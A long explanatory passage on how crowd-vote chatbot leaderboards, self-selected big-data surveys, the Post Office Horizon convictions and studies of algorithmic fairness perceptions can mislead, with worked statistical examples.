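The formula can also predict the result for two models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, which is only roughly true, because a rating averages over whatever visitors happen to ask. When Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on requests to program a game but only 53% on requests for film recommendations.

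Small leads mean very little. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Claude Fable 5 first in the first week of September 2026, with 1507 points (±5) from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 was second, with 1505 (±4) from 72,099. By the formula, a model with a two-point lead would win 50.3% of the time. All of the top ten had at least 1492 points, so the leader would beat the tenth-place model only about 52% of the time. IT之家 noted that the ranking reflects subjective preference rather than tested ability, and that differences within the margin of error count as ties. Other outlets are less careful. Elmarhar (2026) reported an earlier ranking, also led by Fable 5, under the headline *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*.

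### Harsher voters and a stable ranking

Comparing answers gives more stable results than grading them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs compared often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

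Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, but the data didn't include the questions' text, so the questions may have changed in ways they couldn't measure. They think people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. The harsher voting didn't affect the ranking, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

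A fall in approval therefore doesn't show that a company's product has got worse, and approval can stay steady while the product improves a lot. Across the whole site, voters marked both answers as bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time.

But a ranking can be stable without favouring correct answers. It also doesn't show whether any of the answers were good, because a vote for the less bad of two wrong answers raises the winning chatbot's rating as much as a vote for an excellent answer.

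### What experts made of the same answers

Chiang and colleagues checked the crowd's votes on a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They looked up facts online and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues consider this good evidence for the quality of the votes.

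But all the judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two people who each pick it in 85% of battles, without reading anything, will agree about 75% of the time. The table compares the reported agreement with the agreement expected by chance given the judges' overall preferences, ignoring ties.

| | Against Llama 2: agreement | By chance | Against GPT-3.5: agreement | By chance |
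|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowd and first expert** | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| **Crowd and second expert** | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| **The two experts** | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer an expert would prefer in that battle. Averages over many battles were more reliable. The crowd and both experts all put GPT-4-Turbo ahead of both rivals, though the crowd gave it a smaller lead. Against Llama 2, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81% of battles and the experts preferred it in 87% to 89%, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the experts.

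Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the crowd and the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The voters did have the advantage of knowing what they wanted, since they had asked the questions. The comparison involved models of clearly different strength, so it doesn't show that votes can separate today's leading models, which are only a few points apart.

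### Length, formatting and confidence

Arena's operators found that presentation strongly affects votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. They added terms to the rating formula for differences in length and formatting, such as headings and lists, and the ranking changed. Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time, which gives it a 100-point lead, but wins only half the time when their answers are equally long and similarly formatted. Correcting for style would then remove the whole lead.

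The operators later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They acknowledge that the correction relies on observational data and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Longer answers may likewise be more complete. The correction can therefore remove some real quality along with the style, and it does not adjust for features that nobody has measured.

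Confidence is one such feature. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers grade AI-written texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the grade most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

They then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the text was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. Assertiveness and overall grade had a correlation of 0.68. These were older models, and the crowdworkers were grading summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides that they hadn't asked for, so Arena's voters may behave differently.

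*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Splitting the overall score into several dimensions, with accuracy rated separately, made AI judges better at assessing factual accuracy, but it did not significantly improve the crowd's evaluations. People who haven't looked up a fact can't judge it better just because they are asked a more specific question.

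### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released a family of models called Llama 4. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard (quoted in Willison, 2025). This was a different version from the one people could download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that Willison also quotes, it said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the downloadable version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. According to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick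 AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it ranked 32nd.

Meta said it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of the two versions, so some of the difference may be real improvement. But voters ranked the version Meta had tuned to win votes far above the plainer one.

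### Testing many versions in private

Meta had tested other versions too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release. The operators let companies test unreleased models without publishing every score, so a company could publish only its best score.

Choosing the best of several versions' scores overstates a model's quality, even if the versions are identical. If a company submits 27 copies of one model and each copy's rating has a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted two copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, testing 20 different versions raised the best score by about 50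 points.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, as expected. This is correct, since identical models with such margins would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The four places between them were therefore not significant. Arena also objected that the simulated gain depended on how different the researchers had assumed the versions to be. It calculated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until a released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

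New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that wins because of its style. Arena said that private testing helps companies find their best model, "and that is a good thing". That holds if the version with the most votes is the best one. If voters reward confidence and emoji, testing 27 versions is an efficient way to find the one whose style they like most.

Companies also learn from the votes and questions they collect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had together received about 40% of the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that an AI judges this 500-question test, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%,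 against the 8.8% it said the paper had claimed. Most of the gap comes from what each side counts as open. Singh and colleagues' figures add up to about 39% if they include models that anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything.

The dispute has not damaged the site's standing. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the site and that its annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. Rivals have adopted the same method with changes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

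### How 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

Arena's voters are not a random sample of the people its ranking is meant to represent. They chose to take part, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers. Supporters of such rankings often cite the number of votes, and Arena's founders advertised more than 1.5 million in slides for a 2024 conference. That many votes would ensure a very small error only if the voters were a random sample.

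Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much a large sample is worth when people select themselves. For any sample from any population:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions, which measures how much they differ. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and holding the opinion. It is zero if people with different opinions are equally likely to take part. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to be in the sample, provided they report their opinions truthfully.

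Suppose a country has 230 million voters, evenly split between two candidates, and 2.3 million of them answer a poll. Then f is 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is −0.005 for one candidate's supporters, the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points. The poll will show that candidate at 47.5%.

A random sample of n people typically misses by 0.5 ÷ √n. This equals 0.025 when n is about 400, which Meng calls the effective sample size. The usual formula for the margin of error, which assumes random sampling, gives ±0.06 points for 2.3 million answers. A pollster who relied on it would be almost certain that a wrong result was right. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

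In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 0.95% of one candidate's supporters answer and 1.05% of the other's do. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a blog post on Meng's paper, stresses how tiny this difference of 0.1 percentage points is. But it is a tenth of the response rate, and one side's supporters could plausibly be a tenth less willing to talk to pollsters. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's voters from a large survey before the 2016 US election.

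Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Meng could estimate it only because the election had revealed the true result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) made the same comparison for 2024 and found the same pattern. The poll's error for Trump was within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than ten standard deviations in California and Texas, which had the largest samples.

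### The survey that overstated vaccination

In spring 2021 about 250,000 Facebook users a week answered a survey on COVID-19 run with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey's results with official counts. By May, the survey overstated the share of American adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A random sample of nine people would typically be about that far off. A conventional panel of about 1,000 people came closer to the official figure.

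A difference in willingness to respond could produce an error of this size. If vaccinated people were twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people, a true rate of 50% would appear as 67%. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a version of the survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a designed survey of 2,700.

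The American survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that they had built it mainly to track changes over time, and that Meng's framework does not cover errors other than biased sampling. A constant error cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from another's, but the error can change even when people's habits stay the same. If vaccinated people are always twice as likely to respond, a true rate of 10% appears as 18%, an error of 8 points, and a true rate of 50% appears as 67%, an error of 17 points. As the true rate rose from 10% to 50%, the survey would correctly show an increase but exaggerate its speed, reporting a rise of 49 points instead of 40.

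### From voters to everyone, and from preference to truth

The vaccine survey required only one inference, from the people who answered to the whole population. A chatbot ranking requires the same inference. If Arena's voters ask more programming questions than other users, or care more about formatting, another 10 million votes from similar people will not show what a typical user would prefer.

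If everyone voted, f would be 1 and the error in Meng's formula would be zero. The ranking would show exactly what people prefer, but not which model is more often right. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 90%, independently of each other. Voters notice half of the cases where only one answer is right, and vote for that answer. In all other cases, they choose A 65% of the time because they like its style. A would win about 61% of the votes and lead by about 74 points, although it makes twice as many mistakes. More votes would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Similarly, adding to the 40 million votes people have cast on whom a self-driving car should spare would only measure their preferences more precisely.

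One can argue that users' preferences are a sufficient measure of a chatbot's answers. Chiang and colleagues described human satisfaction in their slides as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". For a limerick or a birthday message, whether the user likes it is most of what matters, and Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests. The argument is weaker for recipes, code and medical questions. Someone who votes for a recipe after reading it hasn't cooked it yet and may be disappointed by the meal.

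Some newer sites record more than votes. *DSArena* (2026), which compares models on data analysis, also collects voters' reasons and objective features of how each analysis ran. Researchers can use this data to see what voters reward, but an analysis can run without errors and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### What large numbers are good for

Large samples do reduce random error, which matters because the leading models are so close. With 100 votes, a model that wins 52% of the time is indistinguishable from one that wins half the time, but 10,000 votes are enough to tell them apart.

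A large number of votes also makes it possible to study small groups and rare events. By the time of the 2024 slides, Arena had 280,000 votes on coding alone, enough for a separate ranking. A language that accounts for 1% of 1.5 million votes still has 15,000. Chen and colleagues had 24,508 voter identifiers with votes at least a month apart, which made it possible to show that individual voters became harsher.

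Comparisons between subgroups can be useful even when the overall estimate is wrong, if the bias is similar in each group. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey did poorly at ranking subgroups by vaccination rate in March 2021 and better in May. Bradley told Oxford Sparks, a University of Oxford science site, that such data sets "can still be incredibly useful" and allow analyses that smaller ones can't, but that their quality matters as much as their size. A small random sample can help measure that quality. If Arena asked 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot users to judge the same pairs of answers, it could see how far its millions of volunteers differ from them.

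## Computer evidence that courts presumed correct

Checking a result can seem unnecessary when many people have voted for it or when a computer produced it. From 1999 to 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of post office branch managers of theft, fraud or false accounting, relying on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. The law let the courts presume that the system was working properly. Many of the accused said it wasn't, but the Post Office did not treat their complaints as evidence of a fault.

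### How a shortfall became evidence of theft

The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which reached branches from 1999. Staff entered each sale, payment and cash delivery, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The branch manager, known as a subpostmaster, then counted what was there:

shortfall = amount according to Horizon − amount counted

A shortfall can mean that money has gone missing or that Horizon's figure is too high, and the subtraction can't show which. Justice Fraser describes an example from 2015 in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the main judgment on Horizon's reliability. A manager from Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed stuck, so the manager kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

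The Post Office expected managers to cover shortfalls with their own money. Some managers who couldn't explain or repay a shortfall declared that their accounts balanced, because otherwise they could not keep trading. That was false accounting, and prosecutors could present it as an attempt to hide a theft. Some managers pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge.

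The Post Office, the supposed victim, brought most of the cases itself as a private prosecutor. *Technology in disputes* (2025), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, or about one a week.

One of those convicted was Seema Misra, whom a jury found guilty in 2010 of stealing about £74,000. She went to prison while pregnant. In his summing-up, the judge had told the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money. He had asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a "tried and tested system in use at thousands of post offices". But use by thousands of branches tests a system only if someone checks whether its figures are right. If the Post Office assumed that every unexplained shortfall was the manager's fault, Horizon could have run for decades without anyone recording an error.

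### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, a party who wanted to rely on a document produced by a computer had to give some evidence that the computer was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), required the party to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction hadn't affected the document.

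The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, it concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, explains that people increasingly saw such formalities as cumbersome and hard to comply with. The Commission also cited the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. Horizon's false shortfalls fitted neither description, since they looked like missing money.

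Since the repeal, courts have applied a common-law presumption, developed by judges rather than Parliament, that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

Defendants needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, and this was very hard for branch managers to find. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that managers were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to trace a fault. They also needed access to Horizon's records, but the records of known errors belonged to Fujitsu, and the Post Office repeatedly failed to disclose material that would have helped the defence.

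Keeping section 69 might not have protected them. In the High Court case, a Fujitsu employee submitted a statement that the system had been operating properly "at all material times", which closely followed the section's wording. Justice Fraser found this to be a standard company line. If a court accepts such a certificate without asking what tests support it, the certificate adds little to the presumption. The disclosure failures may have done more harm than the rule itself.

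### What the High Court found

In the High Court case, 555 managers sued the Post Office. According to the Post Office Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the court had to decide, among other things, whether Horizon was "robust" and whether its bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts. Expert witnesses for both sides examined Fujitsu's records of errors, which provided an independent standard for judging Horizon that the criminal trials had lacked.

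Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. The original Horizon was far from robust, and its 2010 replacement was better but still had significant faults. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's transaction data remotely without the manager knowing. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

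In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It rejected three other appeals because Horizon's figures had not been essential to the prosecution's case. Judges had to review each conviction on appeal, and by early 2024 courts had overturned only about 100.

Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which on 24 May 2024 quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met conditions such as the date and type of offence. Scotland passed its own law. Nobody examined the evidence in each case, and ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who had stolen. The Act was probably the fairer choice after so long a delay, but quashing a conviction under it doesn't show that the branch's figures were wrong.

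### Complaints that nobody added up

Many managers who rang the Post Office's helpline about a shortfall later recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. Investigators looked at each case separately, which made scepticism understandable, because a manager who has stolen money also has good reason to blame the computer. If 95% of innocent managers and 90% of guilty ones would do so, a complaint has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 and is almost no evidence of innocence.

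The number of complaints can still be strong evidence about the system. Suppose a chain has 10,000 branches. Even when its software is sound, about 12 managers a year blame it for large shortfalls that they caused by stealing or miscounting money. A certain fault would raise the expected number to 30. If managers complain independently, 30 complaints in a year are about 13,000 times more likely with the fault than without it. Twelve complaints are about 1,100 times more likely without the fault, even if all 12 managers are sure the software is to blame.

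The calculation allows for thieves who complain, because they are part of the 12 the chain expects anyway. But it depends on knowing that baseline. The Post Office could have estimated its own baseline from the years before Horizon, or compared branches that had the system with those that didn't yet. Similarly, a lender that rejects twice as many people should expect twice as many complaints.

Publicity can also increase complaints even if the system hasn't changed. Once newspapers report that some software creates false shortfalls, honest managers may recognise their own case, but dishonest managers can also use the reports as an excuse. The earliest complaints about Horizon came from managers who believed they were the only ones affected. They could not have copied each other, so their complaints would have been unusually good evidence if someone had put them together.

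Theft is a poor explanation for shortfalls if managers who have never met describe the same frozen screen, or if the shortfalls begin the week after a software update. Reports of unexplained surpluses are especially useful, because the people making them aren't trying to excuse a loss.

In 2009 Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven managers, and others came forward and formed a campaign group. There were now enough of them to bring a lawsuit, which finally gave independent experts access to Fujitsu's records. Pooling complaints can show that a system needs checking, but identifying which shortfalls are false still requires going through each branch's transactions.

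### The government's review of the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of plagiarism detectors, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argued that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for AI output.

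Members of the House of Lords were still asking about the outcome of the consultation almost a year after it closed in April 2025. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the official record, contains an amendment by Baroness Chakrabarti that would have abolished the presumption. Under the amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March 2026, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, made clear in meetings that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

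The main objection to reform is that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so requiring proof of reliability each time would cause long delays. Lord Arbuthnot replied that other countries are stricter and their courts "have not ground to a halt". The minister had written to him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany systems must pass formal tests. The amendment also largely avoided the problem by letting in evidence that nobody disputes. Baroness Kidron's question in the same debate would have been harder to answer. She asked how someone harmed by a glitch could prove it without proper access to the system.

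The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*. It also warned of "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to establish in every case that the computer was working. The draft mainly concerned hearsay from computers, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force in late 2026. New rules might not remove it anyway. The committee agreed in June that procedure rules can't decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, and the same limit would presumably apply to a common-law presumption.

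The Post Office is opposing an appeal over Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture are unsafe.

American federal courts have also been slow to settle on a rule. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standard for expert testimony to machine output presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend the rule for now and said it would study a revised version (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

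### Whether people trust a result because it comes from an algorithm

The courts followed a legal rule, so the Horizon convictions don't show how readily people believe computers when no rule requires them to. Psychologists have tested this by changing only the supposed source of a piece of advice.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. The participants then received advice and could revise their guess. Everyone saw the same number, which came from earlier participants' guesses, but the researchers told one group that it was the output of an algorithm and the other that it came from people. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

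weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds and received the advice 160 would typically end up at 149 with the algorithm label and 146 with the human one. Logg and her co-authors found a similar preference when people forecast the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

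*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people also abandon algorithms too readily. In most of its five studies, participants and a statistical model both used application data to predict how well business students had done. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, some saw how well the model had predicted, some how well a person had, some both, and some neither.

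The people's errors on this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

These two findings are compatible. Participants in the weight experiment didn't see the algorithm make a mistake, and in the other studies, people who hadn't seen the model's errors were more willing to use it. Neither reaction follows accuracy closely. People give an algorithm's number extra credit before anyone has checked it, then trust the algorithm too little after seeing a few errors, even if the alternative is worse. A company may therefore keep people's trust by hiding its system's errors and lose it by publishing them.

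Newer experiments with AI labels have mixed results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The label credited the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or there was no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

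Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found that people rated emotional support replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human, rather than an AI, had written them. But a label can lower people's trust in a reply without reducing its influence on them, as in Cheng and colleagues' flattery experiments.

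People's trust in a result labeled as an algorithm's depends on the task, their expertise, and whether they have seen the algorithm fail. Like a displayed rating, the label can raise or lower their approval of the same answer.

### A tested record on similar cases

It can still be reasonable to believe an answer because of the system that produced it. If a program has read 10,000 X-rays and biopsies later confirmed 98% of its findings, its next finding deserves more confidence than a stranger's guess. A doctor with the same record would deserve the same confidence, because the evidence is the record, whether it belongs to a person or a computer.

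The record must cover cases like the one in dispute. Suppose again that a chain has 10,000 branches. In one year, its software creates a large false shortfall in 20 of them, and theft creates a real one in another 20. The software is right about 99.8% of branches, and a prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury so. But a manager only ends up in court if there is a shortfall, and half of the 40 large shortfalls are false. The jury needs to know how often the software is right when it reports a large shortfall, which nobody can work out without investigating the shortfalls independently.

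A system's track record also applies to a particular version, used in a particular way. Horizon changed substantially in 2010, so its earlier performance could not establish whether the new version was reliable. Each later update could introduce new faults.

Breathalysers come closer to deserving a presumption that they are correct. Police in Britain can use only government-approved types of evidential device, and technicians can test a device on a gas sample of known alcohol content. A driver may still argue that a particular device was faulty, but the court has more evidence of its accuracy than the fact that thousands of police officers use the same model.

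## Decisions rated fairer when they go one's way

The branch managers who blamed Horizon had a stake in being believed, and so does anyone who complains that an algorithm treated them unfairly. Outcome favourability is whether a decision benefits the person judging it. It is a particular problem for measuring fairness because researchers have proposed assessing algorithms by feedback from their users, many of whom have gained or lost by the decisions.

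### A random pass or fail

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) measured how much a person's own result affects their view of an algorithm. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The site's Masters qualification gives access to exclusive tasks that often pay more, and workers can't see how Amazon awards it.

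The 579 workers in the analysis read about a supposed new algorithm for awarding the qualification and saw a table of its error rates for different groups. In one version, the rates were almost equal across groups, at 6.2% to 6.5%. In the other, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. It was 0.7% for white workers and 5.8% to 14.1% for workers in other racial groups.

The workers had to answer a quiz on the description correctly before they could continue. Next, they predicted whether they would pass and submitted their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record. They then saw a result of pass or fail, which was assigned at random. Finally, they answered six questions about how fair and reliable the process was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

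Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points and the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. The full regression is:

rating = 4.278 + 0.655 (if the worker expected to pass) − 1.034 (if the worker failed) − 0.396 (if the error rates were unequal)

For workers who expected to pass, it predicts these ratings:

| | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Told they passed** | 4.93 | 4.54 |
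| **Told they failed** | 3.90 | 3.50 |

A worker whom the biased algorithm passed would therefore rate it 4.54, while a worker whom the unbiased one failed would rate it 3.90. By the same regression, a biased algorithm would get the same average rating as an unbiased one if its pass rate were 38 percentage points higher (0.396 ÷ 1.034). An employer that surveyed only the people it hired would get high ratings for almost any selection method.

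The ratings still contain some information about bias. Among workers with the same result, those who saw equal error rates gave higher ratings. An organisation that wants to learn from such feedback can compare ratings separately among people who passed and people who failed. Wang and colleagues similarly advise anyone who evaluates fairness through user feedback to account for whether the outcome favoured the user.

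How the algorithm was developed made little difference to how fair workers rated it. Some workers read that it had learned from "a very large dataset" and others that experts had written its rules by hand. The first group rated it 0.14 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. There is no sign here that the volume of data, which supporters of chatbot rankings often cite, made an algorithm seem fairer. However, the two descriptions also differed in method, so the test did not isolate the effect of volume. Publishing details of the algorithm did not raise the ratings either, and it made workers react more strongly to unequal error rates.

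### Whether one's own result is evidence

A worker's own result could be a legitimate reason to change her mind about the algorithm. If she knows her work is excellent and the algorithm fails her, it seems to have made a mistake. But this can't explain the whole effect, because workers who expected to fail rated the algorithm higher when it passed them, even though it had apparently made a mistake about them too.

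This isn't conclusive, because some workers may have expected to fail for reasons unrelated to their work. One woman over 54 wrote that her sex and age put her at a disadvantage with the algorithm. For someone like her, passing would have been evidence that it treated people more fairly than she expected. Still, every worker had seen error rates for the whole workforce, and one more case should add little to that evidence.

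The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 also depends on the error rates the researchers chose. A wider gap between groups might have had a larger effect. The table didn't show whether the errors passed unqualified workers or failed qualified ones, so members of a group with a high error rate couldn't tell whether the bias hurt them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people generally care more about their own result than about bias. Only 70 participants had more than a bachelor's degree, and they rated the algorithm about the same whether it passed or failed them.

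### The same refusal from a person or an algorithm

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, nearly all from Western democracies. Only two had found that people judge algorithms as fairer when the outcome benefits them, and one of those was Wang and colleagues' experiment. *AI Resource Allocation*, a newer experiment with 929 participants, strengthens the finding. How favourable the outcome was to participants was the strongest predictor of how fair they thought an AI system was, and of whether they trusted and accepted it.

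Studies disagree more about whether it matters who made the decision. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a colleague that either a human manager or an AI system had settled. Among 177 students at an Asian university, losing the dispute lowered the manager's perceived fairness by 1.84 points out of 7, but the AI's by only 0.89. Among 421 Americans, the drops were 2.35 for the manager and 1.51 for the AI. Winners rated the manager and the AI about equally fair.

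Choi and Chao think people who lose out find an AI fairer because they see it as unemotional. In another of their experiments, reminding people that AI can be biased weakened the effect. An employer might therefore face fewer complaints if it attributed its refusals to an AI, even if the decisions and reasons stayed the same.

People don't always judge a decision differently when they think an AI made it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) told 329 people that either an AI or a lecturer had assigned them a university topic, though the process was identical. How people saw the decision depended on how favourable the outcome was, not on who had supposedly made it. However, *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, combined 53 studies and found that people on average saw algorithmic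 decisions as less fair.

People with no stake in a decision, such as the Reddit users who settled disputes, are better placed to judge it, but the outcome can still sway them. In the police experiment reported in *Artificial fairness?*, observers thought an officer's decision was less biased when it had led to success. Later success is weak evidence that the officer was unbiased, because bias depends on how he reached the decision.

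### How England graded students without exams

In 2020, a grading algorithm affected a whole country. The pandemic had led the British government to cancel that summer's A levels, the exams that English universities mainly use to choose school leavers. For each subject, the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to give the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students.

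Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how its model turned these into final grades. For each school and subject, the model predicted how many students would get each grade. It started from the school's results in earlier years and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in previous exams than earlier students had. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

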